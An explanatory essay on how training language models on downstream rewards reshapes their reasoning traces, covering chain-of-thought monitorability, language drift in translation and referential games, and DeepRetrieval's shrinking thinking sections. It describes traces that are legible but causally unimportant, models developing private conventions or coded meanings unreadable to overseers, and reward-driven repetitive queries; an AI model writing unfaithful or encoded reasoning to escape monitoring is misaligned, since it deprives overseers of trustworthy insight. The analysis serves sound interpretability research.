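# How reasoning traces change when language models are trained on downstream objectives, and whether they still explain

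## Reasoning traces, downstream objectives and what it means for a trace to inform

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on everything before it. Many models now write out some working before their final output. This natural-language text between the input and the final output is the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought or a rationale. A trace for an arithmetic problem may set out the intermediate sums, while one for a search task may cover what the user is looking for and which synonyms to try.

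People have come to use traces as explanations because they look like explanations. AI developers run monitors that check a system's traces for signs of misbehaviour. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) count this monitoring among the most valuable ways to oversee advanced AI, but they also collect evidence that it is getting weaker. For example, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

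Language models are often trained on a downstream objective, which scores only what comes after the reasoning trace, such as the quality of search results, the prediction of later text, or the correctness of an answer. The training is end-to-end when it also changes how the model writes the trace, whether by gradient or by reward. Such an objective doesn't require the trace to be readable by a person, so researchers have to examine each system to find out how training changes the text and its value as an explanation.

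### Where a trace can stand

A reasoning trace can come before a search query. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to take a user's question and write a thinking section, then a query for a retriever, the system that returns documents. For medical literature, the query is a Boolean expression, with terms joined by AND and OR, and it goes to PubMed, a public search engine for biomedical papers. PubMed receives only the query, so the trace can affect the results only by changing the query.

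The reward is calculated from the list of documents the search returns. Recall at K is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first K results. Jiang and colleagues set K at 3,000 for literature search. nDCG at K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the first K results, giving lower-ranked results less weight, and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Jiang and colleagues also add a term to the reward for following the required output structure.

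A model can also compute an embedding directly from text that includes a trace. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text so that similar texts have vectors close together. Many retrievers compare a query's vector with those of documents. *GRACE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a rationale about a text, joins the two, and averages the model's internal states over the tokens of both. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also appends reasoning to the text, but uses the internal state at a closing end-of-text token.

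The most familiar kind of reasoning trace comes before an answer or a prediction. The model computes each token of the answer from both the input and the trace, but the trace may influence the answer heavily or hardly at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, study the standard training method for this setting, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores the final answer but not the trace, and this score is called an outcome reward.

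### How a score at the end changes words in the middle

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change a loss, the number that training should reduce. The trainer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This is straightforward when the training texts are supplied, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the trainer raises the probability of each token in example traces.

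Gradients cannot pass back through a trace that the model samples for itself. A small change to a parameter may raise the probability of "kidney" from 0.40 to 0.41, but the sampled word either stays "kidney" or changes to "renal". There is no word halfway between, so there is no derivative to pass back. A public search engine such as PubMed also blocks gradients, because it is not differentiable.

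Policy-gradient methods get round this. They treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The model writes an output *y* for an input *x*, the trainer scores it with a reward *r*, and the parameters θ move along

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this output more likely. The reward only multiplies this gradient, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. The baseline *b* is roughly the typical reward for that input, and subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction.

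The sampled output *y* contains both the trace and the query, so if the query receives a high reward, the update raises the probability of the tokens in both.

A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for the same input and lets their mean reward serve instead. Each output then gets an advantage:

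$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four samples for one question, whose queries reach a recall of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. For the standard deviation, *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on locating findings in medical images, gives the calculation in full: average the squared deviations over the group, add a tiny constant for stability, take the root. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, their average is 0.05, and the root is about 0.224. The advantages come out at +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the above-average samples likelier and the below-average ones less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts it. (Sun and colleagues skip the division and keep only the difference from the mean.)

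With an outcome reward, every token of an output gets the same advantage. In the best sample above, the query, a shrewd remark about synonyms and a pointless digression all get +1.34. The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens of each output, so if an output of 20 tokens and one of 200 have the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets ten times the weight. This slightly favours shorter outputs among successes, and among failures it penalises each token of a longer output less.

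Samples are also compared only within their group. If all four had scored 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the optimisation signal would vanish, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of those outputs were wrong. So when four traces of very different quality lead to equal rewards, the model learns nothing about which trace was better.

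If the trace has no effect on the final output, clear and muddled traces will precede good outputs equally often, and the training updates favouring each will cancel on average. The trace will then change only through noise and through side effects of training the output, since the same parameters produce both. So an outcome reward has no built-in tendency for or against readable text. Training favours whatever kind of text leads to better outputs, whether or not it is readable.

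### The contrastive loss

Embedding models usually learn from a contrastive loss. Each training example has a query *q*, a relevant document *d*⁺ and some irrelevant documents *d*⁻. The most common form, InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the temperature τ sets how sharply small differences count. Say the relevant document has a similarity of 0.8, a single irrelevant one has 0.6, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the irrelevant document also moves up to 0.8, the fraction drops to one half and the loss rises to 0.69. The loss falls when relevant pairs move together and the rest move apart.

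When the text includes a trace, this gradient can flow through the network that reads the trace, but not into the choice of the trace's words. The same parameters are used to read and write the trace, so training the model's reading can damage its writing. Gong and colleagues start from the observation that models lose their ability to generate text after training on embeddings alone. They use the term "reasoning collapse" for the loss of usable reasoning text, whether the text is empty, repetitive, or fluent but irrelevant. Their first training stage adds supervised fine-tuning on reference reasoning to restore the ability to generate text.

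Both Sun and colleagues and Gong and colleagues turn the contrastive comparison into a reward, roughly the similarity to the relevant document minus the similarity to irrelevant ones. They then use a policy gradient to train the model to write text that increases this reward.

### What a KL penalty restrains

Reward training can push a model's text a long way from where it started. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise is

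$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of that logarithm over the model's own outputs is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β controls the size of the penalty for differing from the reference model. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 50%, the logarithm is 3.9. With β at 0.05, the penalty for that token is about 0.2, a quarter of the reward for a query with a recall of 0.8.

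The penalty is larger for text that the reference model would have been unlikely to write. Since the reference model learned largely from human writing, the penalty indirectly limits language drift, a term from earlier work on translation for the movement of a model's text away from ordinary human usage. This check is loose, because filler that the reference model would have been likely to write adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if it is irrelevant to the question. The penalty for dropping the trace is also fairly small, because it falls mainly on the one token where the model stops.

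Gong and colleagues note that the KL term in GRPO limits drift in generated text but not in embeddings, so they add a second penalty on the squared distance between the new embeddings and the reference model's.

### Four senses of "informative"

People call a trace informative for largely unrelated reasons. Sun and colleagues call their rationales interpretable and transparent because anyone can inspect them, but the reward they train on measures the vectors. It helps to distinguish four properties.

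A trace is legible when an outside reader can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The definition deliberately excludes whether the reasoning is correct or related to the output, so a trace that said only "let me consider this carefully from every angle" would be legible. A language model assigns the score using a written rubric, which makes the score a model's estimate of what a person could follow.

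A trace is sufficient if its content lets a reader arrive at one definite answer. Yu and colleagues use a second language model as the reader. Emmons and colleagues use a stricter measure, coverage, which is the extent to which the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They score it separately from legibility, so a complete derivation in a language the reader does not know gets full coverage and a legibility of zero. The two scores also diverged when Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good traces. Encoding a trace or rewriting it in a fictional language sharply lowered legibility, while cutting out paragraphs lowered coverage and often left the remaining text as legible as before.

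Causal importance is how much the model's final output depends on the trace's content. Measuring it requires shortening, altering or deleting the trace to see whether the output changes, because reading the trace alone can't show this. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure: a model may write a detailed chain that anyone can check but that has no effect on its answer, or its answer may depend on steps too vague to check.

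*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Causal importance is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Davies and Bearman, for example, describe traces that work as scaffolding. In these cases, the model needs the computation that comes with writing the tokens, so removing the trace makes the answer worse, but the words do not show what that computation is.

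Reasoning text is useful to a tool if the tool performs better with it than without it. Gong and colleagues test this by giving their model's reasoning to other embedding models, which they do not train. This separates the value of the text from the model that wrote it. Useful text need not be causally important to the output of the model that wrote it. A keyword list might work well for a search engine even if the model would have written the same query without the list. Text can also be causally important without being useful, as when junk changes an embedding and makes it worse. Gong and colleagues find that adding reasoning naively can do worse than adding none. Tool-facing phrasing, meaning wording that suits the tool (keywords, Boolean operators), can make text more useful but less legible.

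Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the traces that best train a model are also the clearest to people. They fine-tuned four open models on questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of trace: raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, after-the-fact explanations of them, and traces that an algorithm had built to be correct. The raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while the algorithmic traces were among the worst for accuracy. Then 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, each rated five examples on a five-point scale. They found the algorithmic traces the clearest, rating them 4.84 for how easily they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 3.46 for the R1 traces. For mental demand, the R1 traces scored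 4.65 and the algorithmic ones 2.31.

That is good evidence that usefulness and legibility do not always go together, with two reservations. The "tool" in this study was another model in training, which is quite different from a retriever. The ratings also measure how clear people found a trace, not what they could do with it, which is harder to collect evidence on.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A doctor asks whether SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, slow the loss of kidney function in adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. A model samples three outputs.

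The first has a full explanation: "The question is about people who have both conditions, so a paper should mention both. Trials tend to name a particular drug and not the class, so the query should offer the drug names as alternatives. Kidney function may appear as a diagnosis or as a lab measure, and either will do."

The next has a keyword list: "SGLT2i / dapagliflozin / empagliflozin / canagliflozin; T2DM; CKD / eGFR". The last has an empty trace.

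All three outputs end in the same query: (SGLT2 inhibitors OR dapagliflozin OR empagliflozin OR canagliflozin) AND type 2 diabetes AND (chronic kidney disease OR eGFR). The query finds 40 of 50 relevant papers, so each output has a recall of 0.8. We assume the format check accepts an empty thinking section.

Measuring causal importance requires an experiment. Suppose someone runs the model many times from each trace. With the empty trace, it writes this query in one attempt out of ten, and the sample above happened to be one of those attempts. The rate is still one in ten with the explanation, but it rises to nine in ten with the keyword list.

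| | Full explanation | Keyword list | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible to a reader | High | Low, except to a specialist | Nothing to read |
| Sufficient to fix the query | Partial: the reader must supply the drug names | High, for a reader who knows the abbreviations | None |
| Causally important to the query | None | High | None |
| Useful to the search engine, if pasted in | Low: too much prose | High, once someone adds the operators | None |
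| Recall, and so reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the group contained only these three samples, every advantage would be zero. Suppose a fourth sample has an equally clear explanation, but its query also requires the word "placebo", so its recall is only 0.4. The group's mean recall is then 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.173. The samples with the explanation, the keyword list and the empty trace each get an advantage of +0.58. The fourth gets −1.73, which applies to its good explanation as well as its query.

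The tie disappears over many groups. If the model's other attempts all reach a recall of 0.4, outputs with the keyword list average 0.76 and the other two kinds 0.44, so training will gradually shift the model towards keyword lists. If the rates for the explanation and the list were swapped, the same procedure, which takes no account of legibility, would favour full explanations.

An embedding system would most likely give the three traces different rewards instead of the same one, because the words of the trace go into the vector. Each trace would produce a different vector, and the empty one would leave the vector of the question alone. Wording would then affect the reward, but only through the similarities it produces. An embedding model might do better with the doctor's question spelled out in prose, or it might do better with the list of drug names.

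## An early case: translating French to German through English

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote reasoning traces. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The models first imitated human negotiators, then practised against each other with the points they won as the reward. When the researchers updated both models, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they froze one model and gave the other a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

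This is awkward to study in negotiation because no turn has a single correct sentence. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that unusual wording might reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a task whose intermediate text has a known meaning. One model translates French into English, a second translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. Later papers cite this one for the term "language drift".

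### The set-up

Both models were small recurrent networks, an older design that reads and writes text one token at a time. Lee and colleagues first trained each separately on translated TED talks, so the English began as ordinary, if imperfect, translation. They then trained the pair together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 images with captions in several languages.

For each French caption, the first model samples an English sentence. Given that sentence, the second model assigns a probability to the human-written German caption. Training adjusts the second model to raise this probability and updates the first by policy gradient, using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The researchers left the human-written English captions out of this training and used them to measure how the English changed.

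The English sentence comes between the input and the final output, as a reasoning trace does, though it is not itself reasoning. The second model never sees the French, so it has to base its German translation on the English.

Lee and colleagues scored both the English and German translations with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. They capped the English at the length of the French sentence because training did not reward the first model for stopping, and it tended to repeat the same token. Extra words lower BLEU, so without the cap a falling score could have reflected length alone.

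### Better German from worse English

Joint training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. The English deteriorated early in training and became less and less probable as English text, as measured by a separate language model.

One of the sentences meant "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". The first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" five more times. The second model still described an older man looking at the table in its German output, but gave him a black shirt. In another run, the first model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human caption contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second model correctly wrote that a child is sitting on a rock when given "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken".

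The drifted model lost some kinds of words more than others. When the human translation contained "to", the drifted model produced it 22% of the time, compared with 62% for the best-constrained model described below. For nouns, the rates were 38% and 43%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the German reward depends mostly on content words, so training put little pressure on the model to preserve grammar.

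Most of the improvement in German was possible without any drift in the English. When the researchers froze the first model, which kept the English unchanged, and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37, about three quarters of the gain. Letting the English change added only about two more points, and the unconstrained German score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across three runs.

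### Why fluent English could still lose the meaning

The researchers tried two additions to the first model's reward. With both in place it becomes

$$R = \log p_B(\mathrm{De} \mid \mathrm{En}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\mathrm{En}) + \beta_G \log p_G(\mathrm{Img} \mid \mathrm{En})$$

The first term is the original German reward. The second comes from a language model trained on ordinary English and is higher for more probable sentences. The third, which the paper calls grounding, comes from a model that matches captions to images. It is higher when that model matches the English sentence to the image that the caption describes. The two β values set the weights of the second and third terms.

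| Training in Lee and colleagues | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First model frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both (Wikipedia text) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With language model (image captions, MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
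| With both (image captions, MS COCO) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The language-model term restored most of the English's fluency, but it could not ensure that the English kept the meaning of the French, because the language model scores the English without the French as input. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented message, "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence "democracy is a political system" would score well under the language model, and two models trained together could in principle come to use it as a code for that message.

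The actual failures were milder. With the language-model term, the old man's sentence became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks, which are common in language-modelling data. Both the English and the German omitted that the jacket was black. Dropping adjectives seems to have been a general pattern. The unconstrained model produced 32% of the adjectives in the human translations, and the language-model term lowered this to 21%. Adding grounding raised it to 33%. A sentence can be fluent without mentioning a colour or a size, but these details help to identify the right image.

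The benefit of grounding looks smaller when measured by BLEU. Adding grounding to the language-model term raised the English score by between one and two points, a small but statistically significant gain, and grounding alone left the English close to its drifted state. BLEU mostly measures surface wording, so it is a poor test of whether meaning survived. The better evidence for grounding is the adjective figures, the examples, and the fact that the researchers saw no substitutions like "punk" when they used both terms.

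Both additions also improved the German. The first model chooses from about 20,000 tokens at every position, and the extra terms narrow that search to sentences that the second model can already handle. In this game, the systems with the most readable English also produced the best German translations.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lee and colleagues did not test whether people could use the English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) ran that test in a different game, in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker model sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener model has to pick the right scene. Both models receive a reward when the listener is correct. The researchers then replaced the listener with people and collected 400 judgements for each speaker.

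A speaker trained from scratch on this reward succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it trained with, but 50% of the time with people, which is chance. Starting from a model that could already write captions helped, but people still did worse after reward training (62%) than with the original captions (78%). Adding a KL penalty raised their success rate from 62% to 69%.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. Their reward-trained speaker described a scene with a tent as "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the last word.

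Semantic drift changes what words refer to, so a sentence can be grammatical but false. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. The "punk" substitution is another example.

Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained listener interprets a message and how a person would. In one test, the speaker produced "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had taken on extra meaning for the two models, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the image was darker.

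They showed that this can happen without any damage to the language. In this experiment the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also changed how both models processed the images, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The fall is small, but no check on the captions' grammar or accuracy would have detected it.

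Freezing the listener removes one source of private conventions. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze it, and used it to reward four of their speakers. Human listeners' success rate rose with three of these speakers, in one case from 69% to 75%, and fell slightly with the fourth.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a remedy that needs no images or extra language model. They copy a model, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the German reward for a while, then translates a set of French sentences into English. The student trains to imitate these translations for a few steps and is then copied to make the next teacher. They expect brief imitation to pass on the regular patterns in the teacher's English more easily than irregular habits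 such as odd repetitions.

In the same translation game, this raised the German score from 15.68 to 28.29 and kept the English score at its starting value of 29.4. Training on the German reward alone raised the German score to 27.11, but the English score fell to 14.5. When the researchers stopped the imitation rounds partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score began to drop sharply while the German score kept improving, so the pressure towards drift was evidently still there.

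Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. When they were also shown the French sentence, they preferred the seeded version to the drifted one in 88% of comparisons. They preferred the seeded version to the English from before joint training in 60%, but this could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons. The preserved English was still not good. For example, the seeded model described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

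A simpler remedy is to keep training on human translations alongside the reward. In the first paper, this also kept the English stable, but giving the human data more weight lowered the German score. The same researchers tested this method again in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) and found that its English score collapsed after about 150,000 training steps. Models trained with seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but assigned a lower probability to human-written translations. Combining the two methods prevented the collapse and partly corrected the lower probability.

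### From translation models to reasoning models

The translation game shows that rewarding the final output can be enough to spoil the text that comes before it, even when the model starts out writing ordinary English. Lu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a different training method, which passes an approximate gradient back through the sampled words, so the effect does not depend on policy gradients. Its size does seem to depend on the details of training. When they capped the length of the English, their score fell by about 6 points, to 23.41, while Lee and colleagues had found a drop of nearly 15.

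Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that drift also occurs in current reasoning models, but the early numbers are no guide to how much to expect. The translation models were tiny and had learned English from one modest collection of talks. A large pretrained model has seen far more human writing, and its trainers often add a KL penalty, which the unconstrained translation runs lacked. In early experiments, such a penalty helped somewhat in the image game, but when Lu and colleagues tried one in the translation game, both scores were worse than with no penalty. However, their reference was a general model of English captions rather than a frozen copy of the translator.

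It also matters whether the reader of the text changes during training. A public search engine does not, so it cannot learn a private meaning for "punk". A model that solves a mathematics problem reads its own trace, and the same updates change how it writes and how it reads. It could therefore develop the same kind of private convention as the speaker and listener that trained together. Unlike the German translator, this model also sees the original question, so its answer may not depend on the trace at all.

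Drift is also harder to measure in a reasoning model. In the translation case, the French sentence determined what the English should mean, and researchers could compare the English with a human translation. A reasoning trace usually has no such reference, because many different traces can validly lead to the same answer.

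## DeepRetrieval: reasoning that shrinks when a search engine gives the reward

In DeepRetrieval, Jiang and colleagues train a small language model, with three billion parameters, to write queries for PubMed and several other search tools. The search tools stay fixed, unlike the French-to-German models, which could drift together because both kept learning. As training continues, the search results get much better and the thinking section before each query gets shorter.

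The shrinking could have very different causes. The model may no longer need to reason about the search, or it may still reason without writing anything down. The training method may also discourage long text in ways unrelated to reasoning. The experiments only partly rule out these explanations.

### One training step

The medical questions come from systematic reviews, and the model should find the studies that each review cites. Each question has four parts: the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. One example, with 27 papers to find, is about patients having surgery, the drug desmopressin, standard care without it, and minimizing blood transfusions.

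The prompt asks the model to think first and then give a query, using Boolean operators and brackets. The model samples both texts in one go, with a limit of 500 tokens for the two together. A program sends the query to PubMed, collects up to 3,000 results and calculates the recall, which it converts into a reward in steps:

| Recall | Reward |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 5.0 |
| 50% to 70% | 4.0 |
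| 40% to 50% | 3.0 |
| 30% to 40% | 1.0 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.5 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.1 |
| Below 5% | −3.5 |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the desmopressin question to two commercial models. GPT-4o's query found 4 of the 27 papers, which would earn 0.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's found 20, which would earn 5.0. Finding all 27 would also earn 5.0, because the reward stops increasing above 70%. The format term is added to these rewards.

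The trainer then has to work out which tokens deserve credit. Jiang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the older methods that train a second network, called the critic. After every token, the critic estimates the reward that the finished output will receive. These estimates and the actual reward together give each token *t* its own advantage, *A*, and PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

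Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the sample. Clipping keeps any single update small. With ε at 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.40 to 0.48 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

The KL penalty in this system is very weak (β = 0.001). Raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% incurs a penalty of only about 0.004, compared with a top reward of 5, so the penalty does little to keep the wording close to the original model's.

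### Shorter thinking and higher recall

Jiang and colleagues trained one version of the model with a thinking section and another that wrote its query directly. The table also includes recall for the untrained model and for the original question used as a query.

| Recall (%) | Publications | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Untrained model, with thinking | 6.59 | 6.09 |
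| Untrained model, without thinking | 9.46 | 7.97 |
| Trained with thinking | 65.07 | 63.18 |
| Trained without thinking | 51.90 | 53.31 |

The best earlier system, which researchers had fine-tuned on example queries, reached 24.68% for publications and 32.11% for trials.

In the PubMed task, Jiang and colleagues found that the thinking section began to shrink after about 50 training steps and eventually levelled off. For some questions the model skipped it entirely. The paper contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1, whose traces lengthened during training.

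In the run without thinking, the queries grew instead. By step 400 the model was earning rewards for long, wordy queries, and by step 600 it was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times. The long outputs slowed this run so much that a test at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours instead of one, and the researchers stopped it early. Part of the recall gap may come from this run's shorter training, although it also had lower recall at the steps where they could compare the two runs.

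The gap in recall is between two separately trained models, so it is evidence that training with a thinking section produces a better query writer. Jiang and colleagues did not delete or replace the finished model's thinking to see whether its queries changed, so the gap is not evidence that the queries depend on that thinking.

Jiang and colleagues scored only search results. They did not measure how well the thinking explains the query, for example by asking people to follow the thinking or asking a second model to predict the query from it.

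### Why the thinking shrank

Jiang and colleagues suggest that thinking mainly helped the model explore. Writing about a question makes the model consider several interpretations of it, so it tries a wider range of queries and learns sooner which ones work. The model needs little of this thinking once it has found a good strategy.

The recall figures fit this account, since thinking made the untrained model worse at the task and helped only after training. But they would also fit a model that had learned to think usefully in fewer words. The account could be tested directly in two ways, neither of which Jiang and colleagues report. One is to measure how varied the queries are early in training, with and without thinking. The other is to make the finished model think at length and see whether recall changes.

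DeepRetrieval also attributes the shrinking reasoning to the critic. On its account, the critic came to give thinking tokens lower estimates because the reward depends mainly on the query, and this steadily reduced their number. The mechanism is less straightforward than that, because a low estimate doesn't penalise a token. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate.

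In an invented example, suppose an output will earn a reward of 4.0, and the critic's estimate is 2.5 throughout the thinking section and 3.5 once the query begins. If advantages are calculated only from the change in the estimate from one token to the next, the token that closes the thinking section gets +1.0 and the other thinking tokens get zero, so training favours closing the section sooner. If advantages are calculated as the final reward minus the estimate, every thinking token gets +1.5, whether it closes the section or prolongs it, so there is no pressure on length.

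PPO usually uses a blend of the two calculations. The critic could have shortened the thinking, but only if the blend gave enough weight to the jump between the two estimates. On average, an accurate critic would produce such a jump only if further thinking lowered the expected reward. So this explanation works only if the critic was wrong in a particular way or the extra thinking was harmful.

The 500-token limit is another possible cause. If the thinking uses up the limit, the output has no complete query and presumably gets the lowest reward. If enough early outputs came close to the limit, training would favour shorter thinking even if the reasoning was useful.

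Poor credit assignment could also have contributed. When thinking tokens don't affect the query, small pressures can determine the length of the reasoning. One is the KL penalty, which can increase with each token that departs from the original model's typical output. The penalty is tiny at this setting, but it applies at every step.

The simplest explanation is that the task is easy. Jiang and colleagues argue that search doesn't inherently need long reasoning the way mathematics does. Their experiments with database queries give this limited support. On Spider, the easier of two benchmarks, a general-purpose model did slightly better when they trained it without thinking (70.24% against 68.79%). On BIRD, the harder one, it did slightly better with thinking (41.40% against 39.57%). But a model trained on a lot of code did better with thinking on both. The differences are only one or two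 percentage points, and they are in accuracy, not in the length of the reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues tested none of these causes separately. A run with GRPO, which has no critic, would test whether the critic contributes, and a run with a higher token limit would test whether the limit does. My best guess is that several causes contribute, the ease of the task most of all, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

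### Search-R1: more thinking and fewer searches

A contrary result comes from Search-R1, a 2025 system in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching before answering a question. Kim, Xiao and colleagues trained it as a baseline for their own system in *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026). They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off.

Training with thinking mode on led the model to search less often and use substantially more tokens for reasoning. When the researchers doubled the maximum reasoning length, the model used the additional tokens.

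The extra reasoning did not help. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the smaller model answered 46.0% of questions correctly with thinking mode on and 46.9% with it off. The larger model answered 47.8% correctly with it on and 49.4% with it off. The biggest drop was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. The smaller model's accuracy there fell from 45.2% to 39.5% with thinking mode on.

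Kim and colleagues give no counts of searches or reasoning tokens. They compare training with the mode on to training with it off, so their result doesn't directly show that the reasoning grew during one run. It does suggest that training put little pressure on the model to be brief.

| | DeepRetrieval | Search-R1, as Kim and colleagues trained it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Thinking, then one query | Reasoning and queries over up to three turns, then an answer |
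| Reward | Recall of the search, plus format | Exact match with a correct answer |
| Training method | PPO, with a critic | GRPO, without a critic |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 or 8 billion parameters |
| Token limit | 500 for the whole output | 2,048 per turn |

(The DeepRetrieval column describes the literature-search task.)

Thinking can affect the reward in more ways in Search-R1 than in DeepRetrieval, where it can help only by improving the query. In Search-R1 the model can also reason about the documents it has found, or recall an answer from memory and skip a search, and a correct answer gets the same reward either way. Qwen3's thinking mode was also built for long reasoning, so unlike DeepRetrieval's model, it already tended to reason at length at the start of these runs.

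The Search-R1 runs, which had no critic, are only weak evidence that DeepRetrieval's critic caused its traces to shrink, because nearly everything else differed too. The comparison does show that training a model to search doesn't reliably shorten its traces, and that a longer trace isn't necessarily more useful.

### Queries written for the engine

As the reasoning got shorter, the queries became phrased more for the search tool. Some of this phrasing came from the instructions. The PubMed prompt asks for Boolean operators and brackets, so their presence alone is not evidence of the reward's effect. Kim and colleagues found something similar in their system, where the model writes small search programs. The examples in the prompt affected how quickly and in what order the model adopted two search operations, but both became common with either prompt.

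The wording that wasn't specified in any prompt is more revealing. DeepRetrieval's query for the desmopressin question requires "DDAVP", another name for the drug, and "Randomized Controlled Trial". It also requires at least one of four terms: perioperative procedures, blood transfusion, desmopressin and anticoagulant.

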